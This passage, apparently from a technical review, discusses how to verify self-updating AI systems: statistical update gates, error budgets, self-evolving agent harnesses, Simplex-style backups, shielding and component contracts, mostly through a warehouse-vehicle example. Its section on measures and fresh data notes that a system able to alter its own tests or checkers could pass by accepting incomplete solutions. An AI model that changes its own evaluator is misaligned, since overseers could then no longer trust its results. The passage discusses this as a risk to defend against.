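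Scenario coevolution goes further by making the tests adapt. A scenario records a situation, what the system did in it, whether the system met its goal and how well it scored. As the system learns, a second program searches for scenarios that the system still handles badly. The system then trains on these, so the search has to find harder ones.

Researchers tried this in a simulated factory on a seven-by-eight grid. A robot had to carry five items between five workstations, in the right order for each item, while avoiding four obstacles. The robot learned by trial and reward. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the best, searched for obstacle positions that made the task difficult. With the same amount of computing, the robot trained on these positions performed better than one trained with randomly placed obstacles.

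The result is about training, and it doesn't show that coevolved tests measure safety reliably. The formal theory behind the method defines adaptation as a sequence in which each version meets every goal that earlier versions met. The warehouse vehicle no longer fits that definition when it loses the ability to stop in the painted aisle. Engineers could still use the method to look for such losses by keeping every old scenario and rerunning it after each update.

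Deliberately difficult scenarios don't count towards the 2,995 trials, because they don't have the same mix of conditions as real use. Salako and colleagues describe a way to use some of them. Suppose the vehicle fails on 1 in 100 stops on painted concrete and 1 in 10,000 on clean floor. If painted concrete accounts for half the tests but only 5 per cent of real stops, the failure rate is about 0.005 in the tests and 0.0006 in use. A failure-rate bound from the harder tests is therefore safe to apply to real use, but only if the tests within each type of floor are representative. They aren't if a search picks the hardest cases within a type. Proponents of scenario coevolution likewise want the final tests to share as little data as possible with the scenarios used in training.

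### Assessment by users

A maker's tests can't cover every place where people will use a system, so Srivastava and Fainekos argue that users should be able to assess AI systems themselves, for their own tasks and settings. Designers of a hospital robot can limit its speed and acceleration in advance. But the robot might also be unsafe because it could deliver critical medication to the wrong room, and Srivastava and Fainekos point out that this risk depends on the hospital and the task.

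Srivastava and Fainekos also compare AI systems with cars. A local mechanic can diagnose a car that vibrates while braking because similar cars have similar parts. Once copies of an AI system have adapted to different users, an expensive examination of one copy reveals little about the others. They suggest tools that query a system through a simple interface to work out what it can and can't do. After an update, differential assessment would check only what might have changed. Early studies suggest that this is more efficient than repeating the full assessment, but Srivastava and Fainekos say the methods need to become more practical and robust.

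Tests by users can't replace large-scale testing. A warehouse owner who makes 20 test stops after each update has an 88 per cent chance of exposing a version that fails one time in ten, but only a 2 per cent chance of exposing one that fails one time in 1,000. However, the owner knows where to test. After three clean stops, the vehicle fails every time it has exactly 2.0 metres of clear floor in the painted aisle, so one test stop there, in front of a foam block, would reveal the problem.

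## Can changes be checked and approved while the system runs?

A warehouse owner can expose an unsafe update with one well-placed test stop, but somebody has to repeat the test after every update. Software can do part of this work by checking a change before making it. Self-adaptive software typically does this in a loop of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. The steps share a knowledge store containing the requirements and a model of the system and its surroundings. The approach has roots in autonomic computing, an initiative IBM launched in the early 2000s to make computing systems manage themselves (Weyns, Bäck and colleagues, *The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems*, 2022).

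### Checking a model before each change

Suppose the warehouse vehicle has to cross a busy forklift lane on its way to the loading dock. If the lane is occupied, the vehicle waits a minute and tries again, and the timetable allows three tries. The requirement is that at least 99 per cent of pallets get across in time. If *b* is the chance that the lane is occupied at each try, a pallet is late with probability *b*³. Before release, *b* was 0.1, so 1 pallet in 1,000 was late.

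The monitor then finds the lane occupied on 60 of 200 tries and changes *b* in the model to 0.3. The analysis step recalculates the late share as 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, so only 97.3 per cent of pallets will be on time. The planner tests other configurations in the model and finds that leaving a minute earlier allows a fourth try, which cuts the late share to 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent. The execute step changes the departure time only after this test.

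One short formula was enough here, but for larger models engineers use a model checker, a program that works through every path the model allows and checks whether a property holds. Statistical model checking instead estimates the answer from many simulated runs, which is often faster but less exact. Weyns and colleagues mention MARTAS, a system that uses statistical model checking at run time to manage networks of connected devices.

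Such a check proves only a property of the model, so it is only as reliable as the data used to build the model. If *b* was estimated from 200 tries, its true value could easily be 0.35. Four tries would then leave 1.5 per cent of pallets late, so a careful planner would allow five. The formula also assumes that the tries are independent. A forklift parked in the lane blocks successive tries, and this pattern would not show up in the overall rate of occupied tries.

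The planner is also limited to configurations that engineers gave it. According to Weyns and colleagues, current systems handle only anticipated changes within the operational domain. They propose an engine that would respond to unforeseen changes by experimenting in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) and adding new components from online "warehouses". They present this as a vision and list research problems to solve first.

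### Assurance cases with live evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Engineers usually complete it before release, but they can leave some of the evidence for the running system to supply. The same structure works for the timetable at the forklift lane:

| Claim | Evidence | When somebody or something renews it |
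|---|---|---|
| The vehicle runs the configuration that the planner chose | Tests of the execute step | When engineers change the software |
| The lane is occupied on at most 35 per cent of tries | The monitor's count | Every week |
| At that rate, five tries get 99 per cent of pallets across | The model checker's result | Whenever the model changes |
| Tries are independent | A study of forklift traffic | When people use the lane differently |

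If the count rises above 35 per cent, the software can mark the second claim as unsupported and hand the timetable to a dispatcher until a new configuration passes. It has no such alarm for the last claim. Updating the evidence only keeps the numbers current, so somebody still has to notice when the reasoning connecting them has failed.

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* states the same aim as a requirement that the running configuration always be one the current specification accepts, even if only the world has changed.

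### Spreading a total error over unlimited updates

The obstacle detector has no formula that a model checker can analyze, so evidence for a new version has to come from trials. A statistical gate is a test that a change must pass before it takes effect, and the chance that the test accepts a bad change has a known limit.

Suppose the limit is 5 per cent for each update. If all 52 weekly updates in a year are just bad enough to fail the requirement, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 per cent. To keep the total at 5 per cent however many updates arrive, the engineers can allow update *k* an error of

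0.05 / (*k*(*k* + 1)).

Since 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), each term cancels part of the next, and the infinite series adds up to exactly 0.05. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the individual chances, so it is at most 0.05 even if the updates depend on one another.

The price is more trials. Using the failure-free test from single updates, with a target of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, the numbers are:

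| Update | Permitted error | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 40 | about 3,700 |
| 2 | 1 in 120 | about 4,800 |
| 10 | 1 in 2,200 | about 7,700 |
| 52 | 1 in 55,120 | about 10,900 |
| 73,000 | 1 in 107 billion | about 25,400 |

The number of trials required grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the permitted error. A year of weekly updates takes about 472,000 trials, three times as many as if each update were allowed a 5 per cent error. If the engineers knew in advance that there would be 52 updates, they could divide the 5 per cent equally among them and need about 361,000 trials.

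A fleet of 50 vehicles makes 10,000 stops a day, so it could collect the trials for the 52nd update in just over a day. One vehicle would take 55 days. A gate therefore suits changes that engineers batch together.

### Why repeated checks need a different test

The trial counts assume that the engineers decide on the number of trials beforehand and accept the result. A detector with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing the first test at the first attempt, which takes 3,700 trials without a failure. If the engineers restart the count after every failure, the detector will eventually pass, after about 39,000 trials on average, and the 2.5 per cent limit no longer applies.

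An anytime-valid test keeps its error limit no matter when the engineers check the results or stop the test. One way to build such a test is to bet imaginary money on the candidate. The engineers start with 1 euro and run the candidate and the current version on the same tasks. They multiply the money by 1.5 each time the candidate does better, halve it each time the candidate does worse, and leave it unchanged after a tie. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the money can't grow on average.

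A gambler in such a game has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40 euros. If the chance were higher, a gambler who quit on reaching 40 euros would finish with more than 1 euro on average, which is impossible in this game. The engineers can therefore check after every task and accept the first update once the money reaches 40 euros, which takes ten wins if there are no losses. For the 52nd update, the money has to reach 55,120 euros, which takes 27 wins if there are no losses.

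### The Statistical Gödel Machine

In Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003), a program may rewrite any part of itself, including its goals, once it has proved the rewrite is useful by its present goals. Such proofs are hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and an error budget.

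The procedure freezes the candidate, the current version and the scoring rule, then reserves a share of the error budget before collecting any evidence. Every attempt counts against the budget, even if it fails or is interrupted. A candidate that passes becomes the new current version, and later proposals start from it. If each test is valid, the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement stays below the total chosen for the budget. This doesn't guarantee that the system will find any improvements.

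Wu and colleagues tested this on a program that estimates the area under 36 curves by cutting each into between 8 and 64 strips. Each proposed change altered the number of strips. They ran 2,000 simulated histories of 40 rounds, with these results for the looser of two accuracy targets:

| Rule for accepting a change | Histories with a false acceptance | Curves solved at the end | Comparisons used |
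|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screen of eight comparisons | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screen, then a 5% test of each change | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screen, then a test within the total budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Confirmation prevented many bad changes, but under the full budget it used 8.9 times the resources of screening. The 5 per cent test did equally well with fewer resources, so the experiment supports testing on fresh evidence more than it supports the budget. With the stricter accuracy target, the quick screen alone did not falsely accept any changes.

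On artificial data with noisier results, the budget cut the share of histories with a false acceptance from between 3 and 4 per cent to 0.2 per cent or less. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that made no difference. Where improvements were small, it also cut the number of useful changes accepted per history from 1.3 or more to about 0.3.

Wu and colleagues also ran the procedure on a real image classifier with 100 classes. Each confirmation compared two versions on 25,000 randomly drawn images. The first candidate was right and its parent wrong on 3,941 draws, and the reverse was true on 954, so the gate accepted the candidate and training continued from it. The next candidate had looked 0.4 percentage points better than its parent during development. On fresh draws, however, only the candidate was right 401 times and only the parent was right 405 times, so the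 gate rejected the candidate.

This shows that the chain of proposal, test, adoption and further learning works. Two attempts provide little evidence about long-run error, and an ordinary 5 per cent test would have made the same decisions. The paper no longer presents its earlier results on another image collection and a simulated lunar lander as certified, because the published bounds did not support them.

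A budget that shrinks forever can eventually block all further changes. Suppose the engineers allow at most 20 comparisons per update in the betting test. Twenty wins turn 1 euro into 3,325, but the 13th attempt needs 3,640 to pass, so it fails even if the candidate wins every comparison. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if there is a fixed limit on how strongly each attempt's evidence can favour the candidate, the gate will accept only finitely many changes.

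### Agents with a frozen model and a changing harness

For an agent built on a language model, most change after release happens outside the model. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for the software around a model, including its tools, memory, permissions and feedback. (Cody's test harness, by contrast, evaluates a component from outside.) *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) gives practical reasons for changing the harness rather than the model. Developers avoid the cost of retraining, and they can change the harness even when a supplier withholds the model's weights.

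*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, a programming agent of this kind. Its language model is frozen, but a small adapter chooses among short strategy instructions, such as making the smallest possible edit, and learns which ones earn more reward. The harness holds the prompts, tools, step limits and memory, and every structural edit creates a new version. For each round, SEA records a certificate with its decision and the share of the error budget used.

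To test a harness edit, SEA's gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the gain, which remains valid whenever testing stops. It then subtracts an allowance for how far the edit shifts the results. To limit forgetting, another gate reruns past tasks before accepting a change to the adapter.

The harness gate may accept an edit whose lower bound is slightly below zero. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ten edits could each pass and together cause a loss of ten points. Wu and colleagues, who require strict improvement, credit earlier work on medical software with studying this gradual decline, known as bio-creep.

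Sengupta evaluated SEA on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the frozen model, the agent solved 29 tasks with the algorithms switched off and 34 with them on. With GLM 5.2, it solved 24 and 28. But the harness gate was off even in the full system, because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for everything else. These results therefore don't show whether the gate works.

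When Sengupta ran the harness gate alone, the agent solved 36 tasks, the highest score of all. Because the gate had accepted no edits, this was effectively the same agent that had solved 29. The difference of seven is larger than either reported gain, so these single runs can't establish that the algorithms helped.

A smaller trial shows more clearly how a gate can stop a plausible change that doesn't work. Roughly half of the agent's proposed code edits failed to apply, and the obvious explanation was that the model had copied stray plus and minus signs from a list of changes. SEA used 34 failed edits to test a repair that strips out those signs. The repair fixed none of them, so the system rejected it, although a programmer might well have installed it.

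Sengupta takes all the statistical methods from published work but leaves open whether their guarantees still hold when the methods are combined. The agent generates the data, helps to write the tests and proposes the edits, while the original theorems assume that these come from elsewhere. The guarantees may still hold, but nobody has proved that they do.

### What automatic revision changes

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) let one agent rewrite another's harness. They began with a single tool for running commands and stored the parts of the harness in separate files so that they could undo any edit. For every edit, the revising agent had to predict which tasks the edit would fix and which it might break. After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the success rate on 89 command-line tasks had risen from 69.7 to 77.0 per cent.

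The agent predicted 51 per cent of the tasks its edits fixed, but only 11 per cent of the tasks they broke. An agent's own explanation of an edit is therefore poor evidence that the edit is safe.

The parts also interfered with one another. The new memory, tools and control code raised the success rate by 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 percentage points when each was added separately to the original harness, a total of 11.1, but all the changes together raised it by only 7.3. On the hardest tasks, the success rate was 63.3 per cent with the new memory alone and 53.3 per cent with the full harness, because several parts triggered the same final checks and used up the available steps. An engineer who approved each part after testing it alone would have overestimated the combined gain.

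Lin and colleagues revised the harness and picked its best version using the same 89 tasks, so 77.0 per cent probably overstates its performance. On 500 programming tasks not used in the revision, the finished harness scored 75.6 per cent and the original 75.2, a difference of two tasks.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out how much a change must gain to be worth adopting. If *Z* is the share of attempts that now fail, *L* the improvement in the overall score that comes from those failures, and *D* the average change on attempts that now succeed, then

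overall gain ≥ *L* − (1 − *Z*)*D*.

Suppose an agent fails 30 per cent of the time and its gate allows an average change of 5 points on the tasks it already handles. An update must then gain more than 0.7 × 5, or 3.5 points, from the failures, because the rule counts the whole permitted change as a loss. As a result, no update can pass once the agent's success rate is high enough. At 96 per cent, for example, an update can gain at most 4 points but needs more than 4.8.

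The ceiling goes away if the gate measures each candidate's actual losses, but testing still takes more and more trials because the remaining gains become harder to distinguish from noise. Cai and colleagues prove that in the worst case, halving the remaining gap at least doubles the minimum number of trials.

Their experiment on data-analysis programming shows that a gate can reject useful changes for lack of evidence. Only 2 of 288 proposed changes passed validation, though repeated runs on separate tasks later suggested that between 26 and 39 per cent had met the target, depending on how the agent produced them. One rejected change had an estimated gain of 14.6 points from failed tasks, but with only 48 validation tasks its lower bound was 3.8, and the gate required 5. Further runs put the gain above 5.5 points on the separate tasks.

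### Which version did anyone verify?

Suppose a language-model agent plans the fleet's routes and keeps notes. On Monday a supervisor tells it that aisle 7 is clean, and it saves the fact. By Friday the aisle is dusty, but the agent still sends fast vehicles there. Its model, instructions and tools are the same ones the engineers tested. If the verified version includes the notes, the system stops matching that version whenever the agent saves a new note, but if it excludes them, the verification doesn't cover the note that caused the mistake.

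Wu and colleagues distinguish between certifying a trained model and certifying the procedure that trains it. Engineers have the same choice with the route planner. They can verify one snapshot of the planner, including its notes, and treat every later note as a change, or they can verify the planner together with its rule for saving notes by running it through many simulated weeks. Evidence about the procedure doesn't certify the notes that one planner holds, because a procedure that does well on average can still produce bad notes in a particular warehouse.

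*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) frames the question as whether the rule driving the changes keeps every version it can reach statistically safe. For the route planner, a practical compromise would be to require approval for new instructions and tools, and to test each approved version with a wide range of notes, including outdated and false ones. The planner could also attach a date to every note and ignore old reports about floors.

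Outside tools are harder to cover because other companies can update them. For example, engineers who can't keep a map service on one version can record its responses to a set of standard queries, repeat the queries every day, and suspend the approval when the responses change.

### A measure, fresh data and time

A gate approves any change that scores well on its measure. Fu and colleagues warn that passing a software test is not the same as meeting the full specification, and that a new checking program can raise the success rate by accepting incomplete solutions. The system under test must therefore not be able to alter the test. Lin and colleagues made the checking program read-only, and Wu and colleagues prove their guarantee on the assumption that no accepted change can alter the evaluator or the budget record.

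SEA uses a partial remedy when no complete test exists. Before a fault is repaired, a model writes a small test from a description of the fault, and the system keeps the test only if the unrepaired program fails it. The final result is evaluated with separate tests that the agent never sees. This method relies on a description of what went wrong, which nobody writes when an obstacle detector misses a plastic sheet.

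Fu and colleagues propose treating each harness edit like a change to safety-critical software, with a written contract that states the fault it addresses, the properties it must preserve, the test that could refute it and the way to undo it. Cai and colleagues report that a system called MOSS already asks for the user's approval before it installs a change, and restores the old version if the new one fails its health checks. Restoring the old version limits further harm but can't reverse harm that has already happened, such as a collision.

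Fresh data can be misleading even when there is plenty of it. A new stopping-distance predictor could run beside the old one for 10,900 stops while the engineers compare both with the measured distances. But if the new predictor would permit faster driving, none of those stops shows what happens at the higher speed, because the old predictor still chooses the speeds. Cai and colleagues have a correction for updates that change the tasks an agent receives, but somebody must limit the size of that effect before deployment to use it.

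Waiting can also be dangerous. When dust halves the vehicle's deceleration, the predictor needs a lower estimate for the next stop, long before 10,900 trials are complete. As with the speed limit that only a supervisor could raise, the engineers can let every reduction in the estimate take effect immediately and send only increases through the gate. For an obstacle detector, no kind of change is always safe. A retrained version may detect plastic sheets that the old one missed but miss dark pallets that the old one detected, so there is a risk whether or not the update waits for the gate.

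## Can fixed limits around a component make its learning acceptable?

Engineers can avoid checking each update by verifying a simple boundary around the learned component instead of the component itself. They verify the boundary once, make sure the component can't override it, and let the component learn inside it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes the aim as restricting a learned controller's authority so that it can act freely only while the safety assumptions hold.

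Suppose the warehouse buys a faster vehicle for its long main corridor. Its brakes take 0.5 seconds to act and then slow it by 2 metres per second squared. From 4 metres per second it rolls 2 metres before the brakes act and 4 metres while they work, a total of 6. The engineers put a speed limiter between the learned predictor and the motor. If *v* is the speed and *c* the length of clear floor, the limiter enforces

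0.5*v* + *v*²/4 ≤ *c*.

With 6 metres of clear floor, the speed limit is 4 metres per second, whatever the predictor has learned. The predictor can still set a lower speed, but no update can raise the limit, so the engineers don't have to verify each one.

### Simplex and shielding

The limiter is a small example of the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, explain that its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers and upgrade running ones safely. The design has a learning controller, a monitor, a backup controller simple enough to verify, and a switching rule. In the warehouse it would work like this:

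1. The learning controller proposes a speed.
2. The monitor measures the present speed and the clear floor, and works out whether the backup could still stop the vehicle if it took over at the next check.
3. If it could, the proposal goes to the motor. If not, the monitor disconnects the learning controller and the backup brakes.
4. The learning controller regains control once there is a comfortable margin again.

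The switch has to happen while the backup can still succeed. If the monitor checks ten times a second, a vehicle at 4 metres per second covers 0.4 metres between checks, so the backup must take over as soon as less than 6.4 metres remain. The margin in the last step keeps the two controllers from switching back and forth several times a second, which Nesti and colleagues warn can make a machine unstable.

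Nesti and colleagues built the design for a balancing pendulum and a small rover. For the pendulum, they used Lyapunov's method, as in the trailer proof, to find the states from which the backup could recover. The rover's surroundings were too complicated for that, so they limited its speed and its distance from obstacles. They also ran the neural network and the safety functions in isolated parts of one computer, so that late output from the network or an attack on it could not disable the backup. One benefit they list is that engineers can keep training a neural controller on the physical machine.

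Shielding restricts individual actions instead of replacing the whole controller. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a program turns a model of the environment and a safety requirement into a game between the controller and the environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has a strategy that keeps meeting the safety requirement whatever the environment does. The shield blocks every action that might lead out of the safe states.

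A vehicle in an aisle divided into one-metre squares shows why the shield has to look ahead. Each second, the vehicle can keep its speed or change it by one square per second, and then it moves. It is travelling at 2 squares per second with 4 free squares ahead. If it speeds up to 3, it will move without hitting anything and have 1 free square left. But it can then slow only to 2, so it will crash in the next second. The shield therefore blocks the increase. Keeping the speed at 2 leaves 2 free squares, which is enough to slow to 1 and then stop.

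*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) proves that a shielded system that starts in a safe state stays in safe states, whatever learning algorithm it uses. In every safe state, the shield leaves at least one action available, and every available action leads to another safe state.

Working out the safe states in advance is practical only for small problems. One game in the 2017 paper has 602 states, but ten variables with ten values each would give 10 billion. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reduces the work by using the time between two decisions to analyse only the states the system is about to reach. Where some risk is unavoidable, the shield in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) blocks any action that is too much riskier than the safest one available.

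### The wet floor

On a wet floor where the vehicle can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, stopping from 4 metres per second takes 10 metres. The limiter still permits that speed with 6 metres clear, so the vehicle reaches the obstacle at about 2.8 metres per second. This happens even though the limiter has worked exactly as the engineers verified it, and the predictor may have learned nothing. Engineers who rely on the limiter have to trust their model of the floor instead of the predictor.

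They could calculate the limit for the worst floor they expect. With a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the vehicle may travel at only 3 metres per second with 6 metres clear, which is a quarter slower than it could travel on a dry day. They could instead measure the grip and adjust the limit to match, but the predictor learns grip, so an error in learning would then change the limit itself.

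*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such errors matter. The paper's filter adjusts a driver's commands to keep a car on a track, and takes the tyres' grip as an input. In simulation, a limit calculated only for a grip of 0.92 failed in every run when the true grip was 0.4 or 0.6. The filter that received the true value kept the car on the track in every run, at grips from 0.4 to 2.0. When the filter assumed a grip of 0.92 but the true grip was 0.72, the car left the track in 73 per cent of runs.

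Setting the filter's assumed grip too low also caused failures, in 17 per cent of runs at a value of 0.52. A pessimistic estimate is safe for the warehouse vehicle because it brakes in a straight line, but an overcautious command can make a car leave the track in a bend.

Sahin and colleagues then put the filter in a full-size electric car and told a professional driver to try to leave the track. The driver never succeeded, and the filter altered 84.1 per cent of the commands. But the surface was dry, and the researchers did not test the larger grip errors that had caused failures in simulation. Their boundary is also a neural network, which they call uncertified, so the evidence for it is successful runs rather than a proof.

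### Contracts and their composition

Since the guarantee depends on assumptions, engineers need to keep track of them. They can write a contract for each part, with its assumptions beside its guarantees. The faster vehicle could have these:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | The corridor lights are on | It overstates the clear distance by at most 0.2 metres |
| Speed limiter | The reported distance is at most 0.2 metres too long | The stopping distance on a dry floor never exceeds the reported distance minus 0.2 metres |
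| Brakes | The floor is dry and the load is within the maximum | They act within 0.5 seconds and slow the vehicle by at least 2 metres per second squared |

The engineers compose the contracts by matching guarantees with assumptions. The sensor's guarantee satisfies the limiter's assumption, so the combined contract no longer needs that assumption. It assumes only the lights, the dry floor and the load, and guarantees that the vehicle stops before any stationary obstacle. The predictor is not in the table, so it can change after every stop without affecting this guarantee. The guarantees cover every input that meets the assumptions, so they also hold when there are feedback loops.

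A new part can replace an old one if its contract refines the old contract, meaning it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A sensor that also works in the dark and errs by at most 0.1 metres would qualify. One that errs by 0.3 metres would not. The engineers would then have to change the limiter, but their brake tests would still be valid.

In logic, a component satisfies its contract whenever "assumption implies guarantee" is true, which includes every case where the assumption is false. If the contract for a vehicle's brakes assumes a dry floor, the brakes still satisfy it when the vehicle runs into a shelf on a wet floor, so someone has to monitor the assumptions too.

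In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) present a tool that combines contracts supported by different kinds of evidence, such as proofs, simulated tests and manufacturers' specifications. They remark that even a small change, such as fine-tuning a learned component, can invalidate all earlier analysis of a system that engineers tested as a whole. With contracts, engineers need to re-examine only the parts that changed.

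Vin and colleagues' main example is an emergency braking system with a radar, a laser and a camera that uses machine learning. The radar is accurate if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The system uses the middle one of the three readings. When radar and laser are both accurate, the middle reading either comes from one of them or lies between them, so it is accurate whatever the camera reports. These conditions covered 35 per cent of cases, which they could settle by proof. They spent all their simulation time on the other 65 per cent.

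To combine the parts, the tool uses a simple bound. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least *p*₁ and *p*₂, both hold together with a probability of at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1.

After eight hours of simulation, the sensors' contract held with a probability of at least 95.59 per cent. Vin and colleagues assumed 99 per cent for the brakes, which gives 94.59 per cent for the whole system. Testing without the sensor guarantees gave 91.55 per cent in the same time, and the method with contracts exceeded that figure in 15 minutes. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall in the wind, the figures were 99.81 and 99.61 per cent.

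The gain is real, but at 94.59 per cent the system could still fail in about 1 case in 18. The results also apply only to the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to later work. In the braking example, the "camera" was a program that added a little random noise to the true distance, not a trained network. A real camera that kept learning could change freely in the 35 per cent of cases covered by proof. For the rest, every update would require another eight hours of simulation.

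### Resilience contracts

A conventional contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. Madni, Sievers and colleagues (2018), in *Extending Formal Modeling for Resilient Systems Design*, propose a "resilience contract" that has looser assumptions and learns during operation. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions when the true state is uncertain. The system assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

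For example, the vehicle might start with a 2 per cent probability that the floor is wet. Its wheels slip on 90 per cent of wet stretches and 10 per cent of dry ones. After one slip, the probability of a wet floor is

0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.155.

Suppose driving fast earns 1 point on a dry floor and loses 10 on a wet one, while driving slowly always earns 0.5. The expected reward for driving fast is 0.78 before the slip, so the vehicle drives fast, but it falls to −0.71 afterwards, so the vehicle slows down. A conventional contract that assumed a dry floor would not specify what to do after a slip.

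The drawback is that learning makes the contract harder to verify. If worn tyres start to slip on most dry stretches, the vehicle learns that a slip is weak evidence of water and no longer slows down when it slips. Whether it stops in time then depends on learned probabilities that the engineers could not have verified in advance. Madni and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between flexibility and verification. They demonstrated the approach with small drones that steered around obstacles and landed after a critical fault, but left learning about previously unseen states for future work. Engineers could keep the benefit by letting a resilience contract choose among the speeds that a fixed limiter permits.

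### Safeguards in recent experiments

Most recent tests of run-time safeguards have used simulated vehicles. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) simulated vehicles crossing an intersection. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), by Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues, tested a simulated car whose learned software had missed a parked obstacle. *GuardAD* (2026) tested a guard for a driving model in a scene where a pedestrian suddenly runs into the lane. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) instead applied a shield to a robot arm.

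| Experiment | Collisions without the safeguard | Collisions with it |
|---|---|---|
| *Sampling-Based Safety Filter*, five vehicles | 15 of 100 cases | None |
| Bansal and colleagues, obstacle in the car's lane | All 10 runs | None |
| *Multi-Link Safety Filtering* | 65.6% of episodes | 27.3% of episodes |
| *GuardAD* | 13 of 20 trials | 8 of 20 trials |

The two perfect results come from simulations that closely matched the safeguards' assumptions. Bansal and colleagues, for instance, assume stationary obstacles, working sensors and working brakes. The robot arm had to avoid moving hazards. Some collisions with the pedestrian may have been unavoidable, since an experienced human driver had 7 collisions in 20 trials. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for catching space debris whose monitors detected deliberately introduced faults. Their case study also revealed requirements that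 seemed satisfactory in simulation but that the physical hardware could not meet.

It is a large assumption that obstacles in a warehouse will be stationary. The faster vehicle takes 2.5 seconds to stop from 4 metres per second. A forklift approaching at 2 metres per second covers 5 metres in that time, so the vehicle needs 11 metres of clear floor instead of 6.

Safeguards also intervene unnecessarily. The intersection filter sometimes slowed vehicles when there would have been no collision. In the tests by Bansal and colleagues, an older Simplex design braked for obstacles in the next lane and finished only 10 per cent of routes. Their new design finished 70 per cent, because it takes lane positions from the learned software and only eases off the accelerator for obstacles outside the car's lane.

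Using learned information inside the safety layer is risky. Bansal and colleagues prove that when obstacle detection fails, their design keeps the old guarantee only if lane detection still works. If both fail, the new design can be more dangerous than the old one. In their car, both outputs come from the same neural network, so glare or a bad update could make both fail at once. They call the two functions independent only in the sense that neither uses the other's output.

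### Missed alarms and missing backups

To deal with wet floors, the engineers might add a detector that triggers the lower speed limit. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of wet stretches and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of dry ones. If a fleet makes 10,000 stops a day and 1 in 1,000 is on a wet floor, the detector misses a wet floor every other day on average. It also raises about 200 false alarms a day, or 21 for each correct one, and staff may start to ignore it. The engineers can measure these error rates by pouring water on a floor, but they can't check the detector before release against conditions that nobody has foreseen.

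A speed limit also depends on measuring the clear distance correctly. If the learned obstacle detector supplies that distance and misses a pallet, the limiter permits full speed towards it. Bansal and colleagues avoid this by giving the safety layer its own laser-based detector, which does not learn. Geometry guarantees that it finds any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor. With *k* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.1 metres, detection of a pallet 0.15 metres high is guaranteed only within 2.5 metres. The faster vehicle would then have to stay below about 2.3 metres per second wherever such pallets might lie. With this protection, the camera-based detector could learn freely with respect to obstacles that reflect the laser, though some, such as a sheet of clear plastic, may not reflect it.

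The backup also needs a safe action to take. A warehouse vehicle can usually stop, but an aircraft can't, and a vehicle that stops in a forklift lane creates a new hazard. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) compared several filters on simulated vehicles with deliberately unsafe learned policies. Only the filters that always kept a backup manoeuvre available avoided every collision. Filters that looked just one step ahead let vehicles reach positions where no safe action remained, like the vehicle in the marked aisle.

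Several safeguards can also interfere with one another. In the traffic simulations of *CoSafe* (2026), safeguards that took over each car separately led to more deadlocks because the cars gave way independently. A safeguard that coordinated the whole scene cut safety violations by 87.8 per cent compared with unprotected driving.

### Learning inside the limits

*Efficient Shield Synthesis* argues that limiting a learner with a shield typically speeds up learning, because the learner has fewer actions to explore. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. With a shield, it earned high rewards early in training and rarely slipped into the lava. Without one, it also learned the task reasonably well but kept slipping in throughout training.

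Those limits excluded only actions that were both unsafe and bad for the task. The wet-floor limit of 3 metres per second, however, excludes speeds that would be safe and useful on a dry floor. Even if the predictor learned the dry floor's grip perfectly, the vehicle would go no faster. The vehicle would also never record a stop from above 3 metres per second, so the engineers would again need separate test stops to justify a higher limit.

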